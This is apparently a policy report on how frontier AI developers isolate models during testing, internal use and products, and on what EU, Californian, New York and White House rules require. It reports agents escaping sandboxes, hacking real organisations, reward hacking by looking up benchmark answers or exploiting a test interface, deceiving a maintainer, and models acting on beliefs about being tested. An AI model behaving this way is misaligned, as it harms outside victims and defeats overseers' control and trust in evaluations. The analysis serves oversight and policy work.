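Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for nine of the 30 agents, mainly developer tools and browser agents. Some of the others may also be sandboxed, because the researchers recorded "None found" when they could find no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. Across all the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found nothing for 135 of 240. The share of fields with no information ranged from 44% for chat agents to 66% for enterprise platforms. If the documentation was accurate, at least 30% of these agents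 had a sandbox at the end of 2025.

Nine could be too high as a measure of use, though. Claude Code is presumably among the nine, since it was the only agent for which the researchers found information on all eight safety fields. But its sandbox is off by default, so users who never change the settings don't benefit from it.

Practice can differ widely even between agents that do similar work. ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites for its user, runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a terminal that has limited network access. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's browser, Comet, operates at the highest level of autonomy in the index and does not ask for such approvals. For Comet, the index lists defences against prompt injection but no documented sandboxing or other containment. Both products can encounter malicious web pages, so it is hard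 to explain by risk alone why the two companies' disclosures differ.

The low numbers for enterprise platforms are easier to excuse. Seven of the 13 let customers set up guardrails but describe no sandboxing. Many of these agents update customer records through built-in connectors and may never run their own code. If they don't, a sandbox around files and processes has little to restrict. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze agents as having "a natural sandbox" because they work mostly with internal databases and the company's own tools. That limits harm to outsiders but doesn't protect the customer whose database the agent can edit. Some of these agents also start work with no person involved when an email arrives or a record changes.

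The count also covers only one of the four settings and is almost a year old. Coding tools in particular have changed their defaults several times since then.

### What the AI Safety Index asks about internal use

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 index in July. The index rates the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, and seven experts assign the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but the grades don't measure how well companies isolate their models, because none of the indicators is specifically about isolation.

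The closest indicator covers whether a company has concrete plans to monitor and control its models during internal deployment. OpenAI gave the most specific answer. A monitoring model reviews the full record of every standard internal coding agent, including its reasoning and tool calls, and alerts staff to anything that may go against the user's intent or company policy. Anthropic had promised to centralise logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them once its models reach a certain level of research ability. Its entry also includes "internal compartmentalization", which sounds most like isolation, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's framework provides for extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if the company judges the remaining risk of an internal deployment unacceptable. Meta promised regular assessments of the risk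 from internal use. The institute found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Nearly all of these are commitments to monitor agents rather than confine them. That may reflect what companies do, but it also reflects how the questionnaire was written. It listed safeguards for internal deployment, including misuse filters, logging, analysis of unusual activity and live monitoring, but not sandboxing. A company that ran every internal agent in a virtual machine would have had to report it under "Other".

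### Why silence says little

The institute found no public plan for Z.ai's internal deployments, but the company reported in the questionnaire that it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity and monitors outputs live. These answers are unverified. Without them, Z.ai would have looked the same as xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the four companies that did not answer. A company with an empty entry can therefore have measures that it did not report.

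Developers have several reasons not to disclose a sandbox they use. Engineers rarely announce routine infrastructure, a detailed description would help attackers, and lawyers may advise against specific promises. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, attributes some of the companies' silence about how they would handle an escape to legal caution. According to the same article, Guidelight AI Standards found in August 2026 that none of five developers had published a complete containment plan, with OpenAI scoring highest at 3 out of 5 and Anthropic and Meta lowest. Anthropic's low score is consistent with its good result in the table because a plan for shutting down a misbehaving model is separate from a description of its sandbox.

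A developer's silence is weak evidence that it lacks strong isolation. After the summer's incidents, a developer with strong isolation had an obvious reason to say so, and the longer a company stays silent, the more reasonable it is to wonder whether it has any such isolation to report. That is reason to ask the company, but it is not enough evidence to fill in a cell in the table.

### Why a stated sandbox may be open

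Developers' statements also have a weakness as evidence, because they describe how a sandbox was designed, which may differ from how it runs. OpenAI writes that its cyber evaluations run in a sandbox "separate from OpenAI's internal infrastructure and the public internet", but the shared package mirror connected it to both. Anthropic's staff believed that Irregular's machines were offline, and presumably would have said so in good faith if surveyed.

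By June 3, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, agents at OpenAI had used the mirror to get online, and models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests for Anthropic and Google. None of these incidents was public then. Even if a survey had asked a perfect question about isolation and every company had answered honestly, it would still have counted some open sandboxes as isolated.

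This is the practical reason for the middle definition to require an outside check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Even a modest check of isolation would help, such as trying to open an outside connection from inside Irregular's machines. An auditor would probably have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's mirror, but might have objected to a shared service with an internet connection.

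Third-party testing of agents is still uncommon and usually has aims other than checking the sandbox. Staufer and colleagues found documented testing of this kind for only three of the 30 agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Testers who study a model's behaviour don't necessarily examine its sandbox.

### Which definition do developers meet?

Developers meet the weak definition for evaluation if the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because two of the three clearly say that they isolate high-risk tests. There is little doubt about this, since the definition concerns public statements and both companies have published long ones. If all nine companies are counted, developers do not meet the definition on the evidence in the table. Two companies state that they isolate such tests and Meta implies it, but five are needed. If Meta counts, plain statements from two other companies would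 be enough, and some may already exist in documents that neither survey picked up.

Developers probably isolate their tests more often than the statements suggest, because running an agent in a container is convenient as well as safe. It is much less certain that those containers are reliably offline. In 2026 they were not, at least some of the time, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and apparently at Google.

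Current practice clearly falls well short of the middle definition. OpenAI comes closest, stating that it isolates its models in three settings and partly stating it for the fourth, but no outside party has published a check of those boundaries. Internal use is the weakest setting, since none of the ten developers states that it isolates internal agents by default. Among products, the cloud coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and Google's hosted agents start in isolated environments, so isolation by default is already normal for hosted agents among the three leaders. On users' own machines, only OpenAI's main coding agent starts with its sandbox on. New disclosures could fill many of the gaps in the table within weeks, but an outside check requires companies to give outsiders access.

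Individual companies have put parts of the strong definition into practice. Anthropic has a set of practices for outside testers. OpenAI decided in August to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until stronger controls were ready, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Each company set its own condition and could waive it.

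Reporting of departures has improved but is uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a first account within about a week of recognising what had happened in July, but Google took about four months to publicly confirm the May break-ins. Nobody knows how rare departures are across the industry. Google and Meta could help answer this by searching their transcripts as widely as Anthropic did.

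## What do laws, agreements and standards require?

No AI law in the EU, California or New York expressly requires a developer to keep a frontier model in a sandbox. The laws require developers to manage severe risks, protect their models' weights and report certain incidents, but largely leave the methods to them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice mentions sandboxes, but mainly as a way to stop a model from copying out its own weights. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to prevent unintended hacking by their models, but did not mention isolation.

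### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Among these models, those with "systemic risk" face the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the models, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

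None of these duties mentions isolation. The duty to mitigate risks sometimes implies it, since a provider that knows its model may attack outside systems has to reduce that risk, and a sandbox is the obvious first step. The cybersecurity duty is of limited help because it covers attacks on the model, not attacks by the model like those in the incidents of 2026. The Act also requires providers to test their models adversarially but does not specify how to confine the tests.

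It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in development, as several of those in the 2026 incidents were. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's development, and under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. A developer that already sells models in Europe could argue that the exclusion applies, but relying on it would be risky.

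The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, the Commission can get access to it, for example through its API or source code. That access may not let it inspect the network on which the developer runs its tests, where the 2026 failures occurred.

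All the break-ins of January to July 2026 happened before the enforcement date. OpenAI's September lapse with a DNS server happened after it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

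Signatories to the Code must consider four risks for every such model: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they define tiers that determine when the risk becomes unacceptable. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, according to the text reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company sets its own tiers, so two signatories could both follow the Code but isolate similar models quite differently.

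The chapter's security appendix lists sandboxes around models among the protections against insider threats, including a model that might steal its own weights or sabotage the company's work. A signatory can use other measures if they achieve the same objective.

This is the closest these texts come to an explicit rule on isolation, but a sandbox can protect weights well and still be open to the internet, as AISI's was in July.

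The Code is more useful on reporting. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Few of the 2026 incidents would clearly qualify. The Code's timetable also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to report one after they learn of their model's involvement. A takeover of another company's production servers, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, would very probably qualify. A break-in at a small website with a weak password is a harder case, because a signatory could argue that it was not serious. These reports go to the AI Office and don't have to be public.

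### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" (statute quoted by METR) and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover certain subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, but it doesn't have to mention sandboxes.

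The requirement to "comply with" a framework can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a developer promises in its framework to run hacking tests offline, the state can penalise it for running them online. The law's effect on isolation therefore depends on what companies put in their frameworks. In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies and identified nine common elements. These included protection against theft of weights (11 policies), safeguards for released models (all 12) and conditions for halting development (eight), but not isolation during testing. Individual policies may still mention isolation, and companies have had good reason to revise their policies since.

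Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event;
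- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The 2026 incidents injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so they could qualify only as deception. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's case is arguable. Its agents took over internal systems and worked hard to make cheating look legitimate, but they were trying to get past a scoring check, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to subverting OpenAI's controls. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases fit the definition less well, because the models used an existing connection. At AISI, the agents deceived members of the public, which the definition does not cover. On this reading, California would not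 require a report of most incidents like those of July 2026.

California law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. It does not require an outside audit. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

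New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline applies only to reportable incidents, however. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a broken sandbox might well have counted. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's wording, which does not fit a containment failure without casualties well.

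### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language on hacking to the test incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

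The two-page accord describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

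The commitments do not include isolation. The promise about hacking implies it, and is broader than a sandboxing rule in one respect, because it covers any route by which a model might reach someone else's system. But a company could try to keep the promise through better training or monitoring alone.

On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. They have not agreed when the auditors must finish their work.

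The companies could include isolation in their minimum standards, but the agreement does not require them to. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argues more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the agreement leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

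This freedom limits what an audit can find. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If those controls include an offline test network, the auditor can check that it really is offline, but otherwise the auditor could approve every control without looking at the network. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since her company sells accredited AI assessments, but the question is fair because the audited companies choose their auditors.

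A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

In October, the White House's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord contains no reporting duty to back up this instruction. The task force's chair may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could write a common rule on isolation, which would give auditors a specific requirement to check.

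### Federal review and pending bills

The federal government also runs a voluntary review of some models before release. In an executive order of June 2, Trump asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On September 9 a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind the review, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished then, so outsiders could not tell whether reviewers looked at sandboxes.

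A review shortly before release would come too late for most of the 2026 incidents, which happened while developers were training and testing their models. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

Three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would also require a licence for each release. None of the three would override stronger state laws. As of early December, all three were still proposals, and SAFE AI was a discussion draft.

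### Voluntary guidance and standards

Technical guidance addresses isolation more directly than the laws do, but it is voluntary. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, listed "model permissions and sandboxing" among the safeguards its members use or are researching. It classed them as access controls, along with user identity checks and staged releases. It stressed that the right measures depend on the model and how people access it. It also described ways to test safeguards individually and in combination, including attacks by outside teams.

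AISI's sandboxing guidance is more practical, but AISI is not a regulator and can't make developers use it. The guidance also leaves testers to judge how risky each test is, and AISI itself misjudged a test's risk in July.

The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, including ways to limit and monitor what an agent can access. NIST launched a wider initiative on agent standards in February. NIST's guidelines are generally voluntary for private companies, although customers and government buyers often ask companies to follow them.

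Irregular and others are drafting standards for the tests. These could help because they would apply to the firms that set up the test machines, but a tester that ignores them risks only its contracts and reputation.

Guidance can gain legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU AI Act requires model evaluations to reflect "the state of the art". If offline testing became the accepted practice, a developer that tested online would find it harder to defend that choice to a regulator or a court.

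China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exclude companies' internal research, so they don't cover the kind of test that failed in 2026. In March 2026 the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, advised people running the personal agent OpenClaw to isolate it strictly, for example in a container, but the advice sets no rule for developers.

### A test environment left online by mistake

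Suppose a large Californian developer with customers in Europe hires an outside firm to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. Both companies wrongly believe the test machines are offline. The model breaks into a small European retailer's website, copies several hundred customer records and deletes some of them. Nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the break-in three months later.

| Instrument | Duty to isolate the test | Duty to report the break-in | Consequence of a breach |
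|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Implied at most, and the exclusion for pre-release testing may apply | Only if the harm counts as serious | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Sandboxes, but to protect weights | Within 5 days of discovery, if the breach is serious | None of its own, but weakens a signatory's claim to comply with the Act |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |
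| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably the same as in California | Probably none | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Implied by the promise on unintended hacking | None in the accord, though the task force expects reports | No legal penalty |
| Industry and government guidance | Recommended in some cases | None | None |

The three-month delay would not in itself break a reporting deadline, because the deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that never reviews its transcripts may therefore have nothing to report. But the Code expects signatories to look for incidents, and suggests sources such as media reports and incident databases. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records. That would work better here, because neither the press nor the retailer knows about the break-in.

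The testing firm made the mistake, or at least shared in it, but the duties fall on developers, and a firm that only tests other companies' models is not a developer. Its obligations come from its contract, so Anthropic's requirements for outside testers matter more than one might expect of voluntary rules. The duties also don't cover a government tester such as AISI.

The retailer, as the victim, has the clearest reporting duty in this case. Under the EU's data protection law, it must notify its national regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But it can only do so if someone tells it about the breach, and none of the AI instruments in the table requires the developer to contact it. The retailer could try to sue for negligence. Criminal hacking laws generally require intent, so they are a poor fit for an accident.

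The outcome in California would change if the developer's framework promised to run hacking tests offline. SB 53 has an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect a developer that honestly believed the machines were disconnected. But the exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so the attorney general could still sue. A competitor that made the same mistake without having promised isolation would not face this claim, which gives developers a legal reason to leave the promise out of their frameworks.

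## What pushes developers towards isolation, and what holds them back?

Developers pay for nearly all of the isolation around their models, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders whose systems the models might otherwise break into. Developers also benefit, mainly through a better reputation, test scores they can trust and products that need less supervision.

| Effect of stronger isolation | Who mainly feels it |
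|---|---|
| Fewer break-ins at other organisations | Outsiders, and the developer if the break-in would have come to light |
| Test scores that don't include answers found online | The developer, and anyone who relies on its safety tests |
| Agents that can work with less supervision | Customers, and through them the developer |
| Slower research, more engineering work | The developer |
| Agents with less access | Customers, and through them the developer |
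| Less realistic tests | The developer, and the public if a test misses a danger |

### What developers gain

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both said to be preparing trillion-dollar stock-market listings. A break-in at another company is bad publicity for a firm that wants customers to trust its agents with their files and accounts. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought the escape was surprising only "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of July, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office website.

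The direct cost of an incident is small by comparison. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That excludes staff time and the delay to research, which probably cost far more.

Legal exposure is harder to judge. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* raises possible criminal liability under computer misuse laws, as well as duties under British and European data protection law. Since hacking offences usually require intent, a negligence claim seems more likely than a prosecution. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security company whose test machines were online by mistake, answered questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action. The fear of lawsuits gives developers a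 reason to isolate their models, but also a reason to keep quiet about break-ins, since an organisation can't sue over one it never hears about.

Business customers care mostly about the sandbox in the product they buy. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, so customers had no direct loss. Some may still ask harder questions now. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sent an alert about the July disclosures to organisations that deploy agents. It said the disclosures make the risk more than hypothetical but do not establish an industry pattern. One law firm's alert is weak evidence of customer pressure, and customers also push for looser isolation when a sandbox interferes with their work.

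Reliable test scores are a more direct benefit, because the developer itself uses them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online were a primary cause of the breach. The break-in did not raise their scores, because most of them already had the answers from the benchmark's public code. But by then internet access had made the scores worthless as a measure of hacking ability. In training, rewarding this kind of cheating also teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

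A developer has a particular interest in accurate scores on tests of dangerous abilities, since an inflated score could lead it to restrict or delay a model unnecessarily. On tests that it publishes to attract customers, it is tempted to tolerate inflated scores. Isolation is also not the only remedy for cheating, since better scoring software can catch some of it.

Isolation makes products more pleasant to use as well as safer, because a sandboxed coding agent can run more commands without asking permission. A vendor that hosts agents for many customers also has to keep their data separate. Both reasons would apply even if no model ever attacked anyone, which probably explains why it is already normal for the leading companies to isolate their cloud agents by default.

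### What isolation costs

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Four weeks later, it described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power those models use as they run. This estimate excludes the sandbox, though the two are hard to separate in practice when each is supposed to compensate for the other's failures.

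Some of the work is mostly done once. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April, took some researchers off model training, and paused development of most new product features. Most of these teams had met their targets by early summer. OpenAI also had to move each research workload to its new environment individually. Other work recurs, because developers have to monitor every run and check each new test.

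Time is especially short for outside testers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that testing before a release usually involves at least thousands of simulations across several models, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Checking the sandbox carefully takes time away from those tests. Monitoring is also difficult, because existing tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking exercise, including the attacks it is supposed to carry out. The harmful actions usually came after hundreds of steps.

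Isolation also makes agents less useful, in research as well as in products. Before the breach, OpenAI set its controls to balance "security and utility", because some workloads needed web pages or software packages. Some tasks are impossible without them, such as the spreadsheet task that led to the first known attack on OpenAI's package mirror in May. A developer that cuts off the internet therefore has to remove or repair the tasks that depended on it, or the new restriction will make models more likely to look for a way out.

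### Do realistic tests need the internet?

The most serious objection to isolation is that it could make a test underestimate a model's hacking ability. The developer might then release the model with weak safeguards, which might cause much more harm than any test has so far.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what models can do. Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about newly published flaws, look for leaked passwords and study the people they hope to deceive. Irregular calls controlled internet access "at times critical for realistic evaluations". One of its scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database, starting with research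 on the company. A model that can't look anything up may fail at that first step, and the tester would learn little about the later ones.

AISI reasoned the same way when it tested agents online with the developers' filters off. It says such choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". Its July test also provided an unplanned argument for realism. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the company's own incidents. In three days on the live internet, AISI saw Claude Mythos 5 invent people and try to deceive a software maintainer. A sealed test with no outside people could not have shown how the model treats real people.

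But that maintainer had not agreed to take part. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that security firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to prevent collateral damage. They do this even with malware built to communicate over the internet. Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that the filters were also off.

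The incidents also suggest that open access often adds less information than its defenders hope. Irregular writes that the website its customers' models attacked lacked several common security practices, and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. By that account, the break-ins revealed nothing notable about any model's abilities. A simulated website with the same weaknesses would have given the testers as much information.

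Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that "we can't put this genie back in the box" because models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not. That is a fair description of the summer, but it is a weak reason to keep testing models online, since the accidental connections were easy to close and the deliberate ones are someone's choice.

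Practice has moved towards isolation, though the debate continues. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off access entirely for the models it tests, even though its chief executive defends access in principle. OpenAI (2026) said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access. Irregular is working on standards with others in the industry, and because it sells realistic tests, it has a commercial interest in how much access those standards allow.

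### Filtered and simulated internet

Between a sealed room and the open internet, testers can filter the real internet or build an imitation.

Filtering suits tests where the agent mainly needs to fetch things, as AISI intended in July. A library of tools prepared in advance, or a connection that allows downloads but blocks posts, meets most of that need. The filter has to be hard to get around, since models have found ways past restricted page-fetching tools. Filtering also can't reproduce a test where the agent has to contact strangers.

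A simulated internet can include imitation websites, package registries and code-hosting services, as well as strangers played by other language models. The model's actions there don't harm anyone outside the simulation. However, the model may suspect that it is in a simulation, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret.

In Anthropic's (2026) simulated version of the summer's hacking challenges, Mythos 5 did serious harm in most runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that the situation was in some way fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies in it were bots or actors.

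These figures may exaggerate the danger, because the models correctly identified the test as a simulation, and attacking an imaginary target harms nobody. Anthropic admits that some of its simulated people wrote messages that read like a language model's. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that the real internet was a simulation, so a model that behaves badly whenever it takes its surroundings for a simulation may do the same when they are real. The simulation can't settle whether the figures exaggerate the danger, because none of its targets are real.

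Suspicion can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models are learning to tell when they are being tested, which makes it hard to work out how they would behave unobserved. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

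Whether a model thinks its environment is fake matters much less when testing what it can do. A model that thinks a network is fake still has to break into it, and its success is evidence of skill, provided it tries its best. Lahav and AISI defended internet access mainly as a way to measure ability, which is where simulated and filtered networks work best. These networks work worst for testing what a model is inclined to do to real people, but live access is also hardest to justify for those tests because it puts those people at risk. Some other tests will still need live access, such as tests of how a model uses information published that morning. Those need at least a live monitor and tight limits on posting.

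### How often do tests go wrong?

In its July review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in 10,000 would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. For 1,000 runs the chance is about 4%, and for 100,000 it is about 99%. Given that Irregular's tests before a release involve at least thousands of runs, a developer that tests several models could reach 10,000 fairly quickly. A risk that looks negligible in a single run is therefore substantial across a testing programme.

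The runs were not independent, though. Four of the six events came from the scenario whose invented company shared a real website's name. If those four count as one event, the rate falls to three in 141,006, and the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs falls to about 19%. A developer whose scenarios contain no such flaw may see no break-ins for years, while one with a bad scenario may cause several in a week.

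A fourth incident has also raised Anthropic's count of harmful runs from six to seven since July. The seventh was not among the original 141,006 runs, so it can't simply be added to the six. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so this figure is of very little use for estimating the risk of a hacking test, but it shows how much the rate depends on which transcripts are counted.

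At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. At that rate, five runs would have a 35% chance of at least one incident, the same as 10,000 runs at Anthropic's rate. AISI's tests were not 1,900 times more dangerous, even though their rate was higher by about that factor.

The main reason is that all of AISI's runs were online, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic has not said how many had a working connection. Its rate therefore combines the probability that a run was connected with the probability that the model did harm if it was. If only one run in a hundred had been connected, for example, the rate of harm among those runs would have been about 1 in 235.

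Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted all unsanctioned actions, including many that failed, such as the attempt to get malicious code approved. AISI's total would be lower by Anthropic's measure, perhaps much lower.

AISI's runs came from one hard exercise with a partly faulty prompt, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and the other five models in none. Those five had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 15.

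Anthropic's figure is more useful to a developer assessing the harm its accidental connections might cause, while AISI's is more useful to one considering opening a connection on purpose. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where the filters are on and nobody has asked the model to hack anything.

### Why developers may do too little

At Anthropic's July rate, a developer that ran 10,000 tests with no extra checks would have about a two-in-three chance of causing no break-ins. If none occurred, it could easily conclude that the checks were unnecessary.

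A developer might never find out about a break-in. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. "There are victims of these models we might not know about," Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal. Irregular says that most security systems protect the organisation that runs them, and that few tools exist to protect everyone else from an automated attacker working inside it.

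Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who have no part in the activity that causes it. A factory that pollutes a river spends too little on filters if the people downstream can't make it pay. A developer is in a similar position, except that the victims of a break-in may not know which company harmed them, or that anyone did. Disclosure makes the developer bear some of the harm through damage to its reputation. But Anthropic discovered its incidents through its own search, so a company that never searches its transcripts avoids both the work and the embarrassment.

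Competition also discourages isolation. If one developer delays a model by a month to secure its tests, a rival that doesn't can release first and win customers. Anthropic warns of "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" and wants an industry-wide process to guard against them.

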